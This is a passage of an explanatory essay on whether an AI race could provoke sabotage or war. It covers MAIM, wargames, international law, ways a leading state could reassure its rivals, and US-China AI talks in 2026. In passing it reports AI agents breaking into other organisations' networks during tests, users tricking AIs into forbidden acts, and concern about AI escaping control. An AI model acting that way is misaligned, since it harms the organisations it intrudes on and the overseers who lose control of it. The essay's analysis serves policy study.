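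This doesn't contradict Burdette and Demelash, because war could be unlikely overall while governments doubt the premise, but quite likely if they came to believe it. People who promote the race by saying it will decide who rules the world are therefore also making the best case for attacking them. Katzke and Futerman cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

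Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to support the case for an attack. They think states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war in October 1962 after it discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. He took that risk although the missiles would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, since the United States had many times more nuclear warheads. A president might therefore risk at least as much to deny a rival a decisive advantage.

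However, Kennedy had photographs of the missiles. Everyone knew what a nuclear missile was, and he could tell whether the Soviets had taken them away. He also chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, giving both sides time to bargain. The Soviets withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

An AI crisis would have few of these advantages. Photographs would not reveal that an AI was improving itself, and a challenger has no obvious way to blockade a data centre deep inside its rival's territory. The earlier crisis shows that a government may accept a grave risk to prevent a shift in power, but the way it ended offers less reassurance about a crisis over AI.

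A war over Taiwan could also lead to an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there even more likely to turn into a war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran, similarly, attacked Amazon's data centres only once it was at war.

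### How could sabotage lead to war?

Retaliation in kind is the simplest way sabotage could escalate. A country whose data centre mysteriously fails also knows where its rival's data centres are, and could sabotage them in return. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the players meet only once. Each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither did. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or losing control of AI.

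Mutual sabotage could remain at a low level for years, as espionage does, but either side could miscalculate in any exchange. If each exchange carried a 5 percent risk of escalating out of control, five would carry a combined risk of about 23 percent. The victim may also take an attack more seriously than the attacker intended because AI infrastructure, as IAPS notes, is closely connected with the rest of a country's economic and military power.

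Promises made in advance could make this worse. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by committing to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening them, and making them difficult for a rival to understand, though they admit this would be risky. If China had publicly promised to sabotage a recursion and the United States had publicly promised to retaliate, each government would be relying on the other to break its word. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so the United States might well assume China was bluffing.

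A victim could also blame the wrong country. In one of RAND's exercises, participants played the president's most senior national security advisers, meeting after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was responsible was a key need, because it would shape the international response.

It has become more plausible that a government could mistake an accidental AI intrusion for sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during tests in 2026. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory this way, the American government could explain that it was an accident, but Beijing would know that it would say the same if it were guilty. Deliberate sabotage could also be hard to attribute. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could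 use AI to imitate another country's methods, and that investigators might find no clear operator behind a swarm of autonomous agents.

Uncertainty about who was responsible for an attack can make war more likely even if the victim never blames an innocent country, because an attacker that expects to escape punishment may be bolder.

Governments may also strike too early because their intelligence is poor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to watch the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A challenger that expected the leader to hurry would want to strike sooner, and the leader, expecting this, would have more reason to hurry.

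False intelligence can lead a military to prepare to use force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to prepare an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

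The episode is relevant because the supposed danger was a weapons programme and the planned response was force against a nuclear power's vessel. It did not involve sabotaging AI, and stopping a ship would not necessarily have started a war, despite the headline. Analysts would probably use AI to judge a rival's AI, so they could make the same kind of mistake. The purpose of an AI project is also much harder to check than a ship's cargo, because nobody could settle the question by opening a container.

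### The problem of Russia

Hendrycks and Khoja worry about Russia because a nuclear power with a weak AI industry might turn to war for lack of other options. China can try to catch up, and sabotage might give it time to do so, but a delay alone would do little for Russia.

Russia's interest in the lower rungs of the escalation ladder therefore depends on being able to steal a model. A stolen model could bring Russia close to the leader at once if it had enough chips to run it. If better security at American laboratories prevented theft, Russia would have to choose between missile strikes, threats and accepting the American lead.

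Threats seem the most likely of these responses. Russia could put its nuclear forces on higher alert, demand inspections, or threaten to use nuclear weapons if anyone interfered with those forces. It could also invest in weapons that the leading country's AI would struggle to stop. All of these would be less risky than attacking the United States, although a higher alert would increase the danger of accidents. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Russian military planners have recently raised the idea of limited nuclear strikes, so Moscow may not consider nuclear use unthinkable.

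MAIM offers little to a state like Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that mutual vulnerability will lead rivals to negotiate, but Russia has few AI projects that others could threaten or that it could give up in a bargain. It would need some assurance that the leader's AI would not undermine its nuclear deterrent.

### What happens in wargames?

Because there are no real cases to study, researchers have run games in which people act out the race. The best known, *Intelligence Rising*, typically has four teams, which play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. The game's developers based their conclusions on what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

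Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments which thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said this concern had grown over time. Companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but neglect it internally.

"Sometimes" could mean three games or 20, so we can't tell how often challengers strike. But players in a game about technology policy did choose force without anyone telling them to. Once they were losing, they made the same inference as Hendrycks and colleagues. The players in the two exercises David Abecassis watched also chose sabotage.

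In RAND's exercises, participants recommend what the American government should do after some event involving AGI, rather than playing both sides of a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a set of these exercises called "Two Moonshots". The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

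This result is the most informative. It supports Burdette and Demelash's view that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage makes governments more aggressive, and it indicates that the same belief would make them skip checks that might catch a mistake. The group disagreed about the meaning of a word, and then about how much force to use.

These games can't be used to estimate the probability of war. Nobody dies if players misjudge a nuclear crisis, so they may take risks that a president wouldn't. They also know the game is about AI and expect something dramatic to happen before it ends, whereas real officials would have spent years hearing that AI was mainly an economic matter. The designers also decide how well sabotage works, and players learn from that whether it is worth trying.

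The games also have biases in the other direction. Players who enjoy long discussions of AI safety may be more cautious about powerful AI than the generals and politicians who would be in charge, and they don't have to worry about looking weak in public. The games are most useful for finding out what people overlook. The need to identify an attacker and the temptation to bypass normal procedures would deserve a government's attention even if every game had ended peacefully.

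### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the unilateral and coercive act is the bid for dominance.

A threat to sabotage a project is coercive, since its purpose is to make another government give up something it wants, but a threat to resist an invasion is coercive too. The disagreement is about whether building a superintelligence wrongs other countries in a way that entitles them to use force before anyone has used the AI against them.

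Under the United Nations Charter, a state's AI project generally doesn't give a rival the right to use force against it. Article 2(4) prohibits both using force against another state and threatening to use it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression is also about armed force, so a state that trains an AI in its own territory has not committed aggression, however alarming its plans. A state that openly threatened to bomb the data centre might already have broken the Charter.

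Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an armed attack arrives. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

An AI project fits this test badly. A recursion that took several months would leave time to deliberate, and once the leader had an AI that could attack at any moment, sabotage would probably come too late. Some lawyers would ask instead whether the state had reached its last realistic chance to defend itself. That test suits AI better, but it still requires good evidence that the leader means to attack. A government that could show only that the leader *would be able* to attack would be arguing for preventive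 war, which most lawyers reject.

In a similar case in 1981, all members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council can authorise force against a threat to peace that isn't imminent, and a panel that advised the UN secretary-general in 2004 thought that states worried about such threats should go to the Council first. But the United States, China and Russia can all veto its decisions, so it could never authorise an attack on an AI project in any of the three.

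Governments have not always cared much about the rule. Few complained when Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to loosen for AI too, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about what governments will come to tolerate, but it would be hard to call it progress if states got used to bombing one another's computers on suspicion.

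Covert cyber sabotage has a less certain legal status. Interfering with a training run might not count as force if it broke nothing and hurt nobody, though it could still violate the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn agreed that Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges, was a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. The distinction matters for escalation because the victim of an armed attack may lawfully use force in return.

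The just-war tradition, the body of moral thought about when war is permissible, is slightly more open to early action. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, denied in 1625 that fear of a neighbour's growing power could justify a war. Emer de Vattel, in 1758, was more permissive if the rising state had already shown itself to be unjust and ambitious. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought a state could strike first if its rival clearly intended to injure it, was actively preparing to do so, and waiting would make the rival much more dangerous.

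A recursion might satisfy the last of Walzer's conditions, because waiting could leave the challenger defenceless. Intent is harder to show. A government's announcement that it would use superintelligence to overthrow its enemies would be evidence of intent, but merely wanting to stay ahead is normal for a great power. The commitment problem also weakens the challenger's case, because it explains why a state may fear a rival that has no hostile plans. The challenger would then be attacking that rival for what it might later become.

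Just-war thinkers also ask whether force is a last resort, whether it is likely to succeed, and whether the harm is proportionate. Brief, reversible interference with a recursion might pass these tests. Bombing a data centre that also runs hospitals' software would be much less likely to pass if it would delay the project by only a few months and might start a nuclear war.

The justification changes if the challenger fears an AI that nobody controls. The leader may intend no harm, so the challenger can't claim to be defending itself against an aggressor. It would be more like a man who breaks into his neighbour's garage to stop him from experimenting with explosives. International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to avoid a grave and imminent peril, but the excuse doesn't cover aggression, and courts have applied it strictly. In 1997 the International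 Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, because Hungary hadn't shown that the peril was certain and imminent enough. A challenger would probably find this even harder to show for superintelligence, because experts disagree about its dangers far more than engineers disagree about dams.

A challenger that objected only to the values in its rival's AI would have the weakest case. The Charter protects governments from attack whether or not their neighbours approve of their beliefs, and the religious wars of early modern Europe gave people good reason to want such a rule. The objection becomes more serious if the AI would enforce those values on the challenger's people and never let them choose differently, because they would lose their political independence, which the Charter protects. But the challenger would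 then be objecting to conquest, and it would have nearly the same objection if the conqueror's values were admirable.

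## Can the leading side give its rivals reason not to strike?

A leader can make an attack less likely by reducing its rivals' fear of what it will do if it wins. Patell and Guest call this strategy *restraint*. The United States, which they treat as the likely leader, would show that it won't threaten any other country's survival, even if it has an AI that makes doing so easy. It could still grow rich from the AI and remain the strongest country in the world.

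Patell and Guest argue that reassuring adversaries would serve the United States' own interests, because a war with a near-equal would do the country enormous harm even if it won. They are answering an objection that some Americans would raise to giving adversaries any reassurance. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

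### Why would rivals doubt the promise?

Rivals have a general reason to doubt the leader's promises, since nobody could force the leader to keep its word once it had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest divide this commitment problem into two parts, the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The *power shift problem* is that a promise made today has to bind a government that will later be far stronger. A government that keeps its treaties because it needs allies and trade may stop needing either. A trillion-dollar penalty would alarm the US Treasury today, but it might not deter the government from breaking its promise if powerful AI had made the economy many times larger.

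The *type shift problem* is that the leading side's intentions may change, either because a new president takes office or because the power that comes with a decisive AI advantage is tempting. No official has ever held that much power, so nobody's record shows how they would behave with it. The leading side could therefore be sincere and have an excellent record, yet still fail to reassure its rivals.

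### Which signals would an aggressive leader copy?

Anyone can make a promise, so political scientists look for signals that require some sacrifice from the sender. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's list of four kinds: sunk costs, installment costs, tying hands and reducible costs.

A *sunk cost* is one a government pays immediately, whatever it does afterwards, such as the cost of mobilising troops. An *installment cost* is one it pays later, again whatever it does, such as the cost of maintaining a base in another country. Both can show that a government is willing to fight, because a government that didn't care much about the dispute might not pay them.

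Neither works for showing restraint, because an aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful leader does, since it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. For example, a US president who planned to dominate China with AI would willingly scrap a hundred bombers as a gesture of goodwill, then carry out the plan once the AI was ready.

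*Tying hands* penalizes the leader only if it breaks its promise. The usual method is to make the promise publicly, which puts the country's reputation at stake. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a country that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate with it later, but this would matter little to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a president might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

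With a *reducible cost*, the leader pays in advance and recovers the money by behaving as promised. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce its losses in a war. To show restraint, the leader would hand over a deposit that it would lose if it attacked. This doesn't depend on voters or foreign opinion, but the deposit has to be worth more to the leader than domination.

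### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest model "tying hands" as a game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It accepts a penalty, m, that it will incur if it uses a decisive advantage against the challenger. The challenger then decides whether to attack. If the challenger doesn't attack, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

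An aggressive leader values domination at V. It holds back only if

m ≥ V

Suppose, for illustration, that domination is worth 10 to the leader. A penalty of 9 still leaves it a net gain of 1, so it breaks its promise. The penalty must be at least 10 to restrain it.

With a penalty that large, both kinds of leader accept it and hold back. The challenger never finds out which kind it was facing, and it doesn't need to. For the challenger to learn the leader's intentions from the penalty, an aggressive leader would have to prefer an immediate war to accepting it. If the leader would lose 4 in a war, that requires a penalty of at least 14. The leader must also think, as few would, that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as the war, perhaps because its rival might then build powerful AI too.

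The model represents the type shift problem as a chance, p, that the leader will eventually use its advantage to dominate the challenger. Suppose the challenger would lose 10 from domination and 4 from war. It attacks if 10p is more than 4, which means it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 percent. The leader can therefore prevent an attack by persuading the challenger that the chance is lower than that, even if it can't prove that it is harmless.

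That calculation treats the decisive advantage as certain, although a challenger might doubt that the leader will ever get one. Patell and Guest argue that such doubts make restraint much easier, and a small extension of their formula can illustrate by how much. If q is the chance that the advantage arises, the challenger attacks when

p > cost of attacking / (10 × q)

| Cost of attacking | Advantage is certain | Advantage has a 50% chance | Advantage has a 20% chance |
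|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (war) | Attacks if p is above 40% | Attacks if p is above 80% | Never attacks |
| 1 (cheap sabotage) | Attacks if p is above 10% | Attacks if p is above 20% | Attacks if p is above 50% |

If the leader has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, the challenger's threshold for going to war rises from a 40 to an 80 percent chance that the leader would use that advantage to destroy it. The challenger could therefore think its destruction probable in that case and still decide to wait, so modest reassurance from the leader can be enough to prevent a strike.

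Doubt about whether the advantage will arise also reduces the penalty that the leader has to accept. Suppose the challenger doesn't know how much a future president would value domination, and thinks any value from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Bringing the chance of exploitation down to 40 percent takes a penalty of at least 12 if the advantage is certain, but only 4 if it has an even chance of arising.

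Sabotage that carries little loss for the challenger is much harder to prevent this way. A challenger that would lose only 1 by disabling the project would do so if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of exploitation, even if the advantage had only a 50 percent chance of arising. The table assumes that attacks always work. If sabotage worked only half the time, the thresholds in the bottom row would double, but the challenger would still resort to sabotage at a much lower chance of exploitation than would lead it to war. A leader could thus reassure its rivals enough to prevent missile strikes and still face their attempts to hack the project.

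The benefit of uncertainty may not last either. If the leader's AI kept improving and the challenger came to believe that a decisive advantage was 90 percent likely, the threshold for war would fall from 80 to about 44 percent. The leader would then have to be more reassuring, while its growing power made that harder.

### What could Washington do now?

Some measures Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty. Congress could demand more information about special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. At present the defence secretary can limit some reports on these programmes to a handful of people in Congress.

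Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The requirement would need careful wording to cover an attack by AI, which might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which might not cover such an attack. Covert action would need its own rules, because a president can sometimes delay telling Congress about it.

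A determined president could ignore such laws or persuade Congress to repeal them. But repeal takes time and happens in public, so it would warn other countries that American intentions had changed. (They might respond to the warning by attacking.)

Patell and Guest recognise that reassurance can backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly published rules for AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have such weapons. That could speed up the race or even provoke the attack the rules were meant to prevent.

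### Deposits, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy its rivals, rather than relying on its wish to avoid a penalty. For example, the United States could build AIs that lacked the ability to design decisive weapons. Special hardware on the chips could perhaps enforce this limit, though the hardware might take several years to develop. But an AI that only did ordinary science might still discover something that people could turn into such a weapon.

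They describe three more speculative mechanisms, and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to any of them today.

In *escrow*, a neutral party would hold something valuable that the leader would lose if it broke its promise not to attack. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the leader could attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

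The main flaw is that a deposit small enough for Congress to accept might be trivial compared with domination. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that AI couldn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but a president seems very unlikely to give up world domination to recover an artefact such as the Declaration of Independence. The leader might also recover its deposit by force, unless the host destroyed it first.

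*Active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their main flaw is that the owner could fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. A weapon that switched itself off over a rival's territory would be easier to trust, because it would only need to detect its location. The shields would also have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, since otherwise the leader could attack with its other weapons.

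*Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike by disabling something the attacker needed, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a party reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The main flaw is false alarms, which an enemy could cause by forging evidence of an attack. A way to cancel the punishment would solve this, but a leader with a decisive advantage could probably also use it to escape punishment for a real attack.

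### Could an AI with fixed values keep the promise?

Human leaders are bad at making permanent promises because they can change their minds. An AI with locked values couldn't change its mind, so it might be able to make a lasting commitment on their behalf. Rendall and colleagues mention that artificial general intelligence might let countries make binding commitments, which could help them coerce each other as well as cooperate. An AI that could bind its owner to spare a rival could also bind its owner to carry out a threat.

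Patell and Guest propose that developers write respect for sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their AIs should behave, and train the AIs to act accordingly. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

In the modest version, the rule is a signal. The government could make it harder to drop by requiring a public process for changing it, auditing any removal, and letting very few people use AI versions without it. In the ambitious version, every American AI would always refuse to help destroy another country, whoever was president, so a newly aggressive government couldn't use its most powerful tool for that purpose.

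The rule is also narrow. China wouldn't have to agree with the AI about democracy or religion, as long as the AI left the Chinese state alone. Loading fixed values into an AI therefore doesn't always add to the case for sabotage. A rival has more reason to strike if the AI will permanently enforce the leading side's way of life, but less if it will permanently enforce only a rule against conquest.

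Even a narrow rule needs interpretation. An AI that respected sovereignty would need to know whose sovereignty applied in Taiwan, and the Shanghai Communiqué records disagreements over Taiwan's status. Governments also stretch such rules. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defence of another nation, and a president could describe destroying a rival the same way.

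A challenger would have to believe that every American AI it knew about followed the rule, and that there were no others. Both are very hard to check. Users can still trick AIs into doing things their developers have forbidden. Anyone with a copy of a model can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so an inspector would need to confirm that nobody had altered it since the last visit. Ruling out secret AIs would mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

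AIs increasingly help to build their successors, so the rule would have to stop an AI from building one that lacked it. If the rule had, say, a 95 percent chance of surviving each new generation, its chance of surviving ten generations would be about 60 percent. At 99 percent per generation, it would be about 90 percent. An intelligence recursion could produce those generations quickly, with few people checking.

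Safety researchers want to be able to change an AI's goals because they expect to make mistakes. A permanent lock on those goals would prevent this. Patell and Guest also warn that the same technology could lock in malicious principles. *Against racing to AGI* adds that careless development could lock in some values and leave the world permanently worse than it might have been. So a lock could make a challenger less afraid of conquest but more afraid of an AI that nobody controls.

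The two governments might each hold a key to the AI, so that correcting or changing it required both keys. However, a leader with a decisive advantage could presumably build another AI that required only its own key.

The most serious problem is that a challenger has to decide on sabotage before there is a finished AI to inspect. It has only a promise from human leaders about how they will build one, and it already has reason to doubt their promises. The leader could put the rule into earlier, weaker systems and let its rivals test them, but good behaviour from a weak AI doesn't guarantee it from a much stronger one. A locked AI might reassure rivals once it was running, if they could verify the lock, but something else would have to prevent sabotage until then.

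### Would it be easier not to get so far ahead?

A leader that relies on restraint may still get a decisive advantage, but it tries to make that advantage harmless. It could instead avoid getting one by keeping capabilities roughly balanced, agreeing to limits that both sides can check, or not building the system.

A balance of power may not require equal AI capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* presents AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A decisive advantage might require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, though people who want to race seem to think that at some level a one-level lead will be enough. If the gap must be large, the leader could stay slightly ahead without frightening anyone into a war. Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing models or by training their own on the leader's outputs.

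The obvious threat to a balance of AI capabilities is a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because the leader could advance through many levels of capability before anyone else reacted. Balance also gives more actors access to dangerous AI, and it does little for Russia.

Limits that both sides can check would reassure rivals more reliably. *Against racing to AGI* gives invented payoffs for two countries deciding whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each would get 2, but the paper reduces this to 1 because a race makes AI catastrophes and nuclear war more likely.

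With these payoffs, each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. (Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a trust dilemma, would dispute the payoff of 4 for winning.) Inspections could change that. Suppose a country that races secretly wins if it goes undetected, but ends up in a mutual race if its rival notices in time. Cheating is then worse on average than mutual restraint if the chance of detection is above one in three. Under the original payoff of 2 for a mutual race, the chance would have to be above one in two. Imperfect inspections can therefore prevent a more dangerous race more easily, provided both governments understand the danger.

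Such limits are also easier to check than a locked AI. Inspectors can look for chips and large training runs, which exist before the dangerous system does, rather than having to predict how an AI will behave after its owner has gained a decisive advantage.

If nobody built the system, the leader could not use it for conquest or to impose its own values, and the system could not escape control. Governments would still have to rule out secret projects, and they would give up enormous benefits, perhaps for a long time. But the leader has its own reasons to want the ability to stop. *Against racing to AGI* argues that testing an AI for danger is of little use if the developer can't stop when the test goes badly. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Rivals may find it easier to believe a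 leader that stops for its own safety than one that promises to treat them well after it wins.

The paper also says technical research alone can't produce a political agreement that discourages the loser of a race from starting a preventive war. Governments need time and some openness to reach such an agreement, and a race leaves them with less of both.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

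The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

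*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where China writes "AI". This could cause trouble if the talks ever turn to red lines, because some people would take a ban on "superintelligence" to cover every chatbot, while others would take it to cover only AI far beyond human ability.

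Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

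Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never take major military action by itself. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account says only that the countries should keep AI under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that it mentions no specific limits on military systems. The Czech report also recalls that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. The new understanding covers more decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor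 it.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI session planned for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

By Patell and Guest's standards, most of this does little to prove a leader's good faith, because an insincere leader could say the same things. They still think regular diplomacy is worthwhile, since it renews old assurances and lets a leader find out whether its rivals believe them. The incident channel could also be useful after an accidental AI intrusion.

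The understanding about human control does nothing to prevent conquest, because a president who personally ordered an AI to disable China's nuclear forces would be complying with it. The understanding could, however, make an accidental war less likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that faster military decisions could leave no time for hotline calls, and human involvement might preserve some of that time.

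American chip policy makes it harder to reassure China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official in Beijing could reasonably see this as an attempt to widen the gap, even if an American who fears Chinese AI might find it sensible.

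On 3 December the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors could produce some of the evidence a worried rival would want, but the milestones announced that day include no plan to share it with Beijing.
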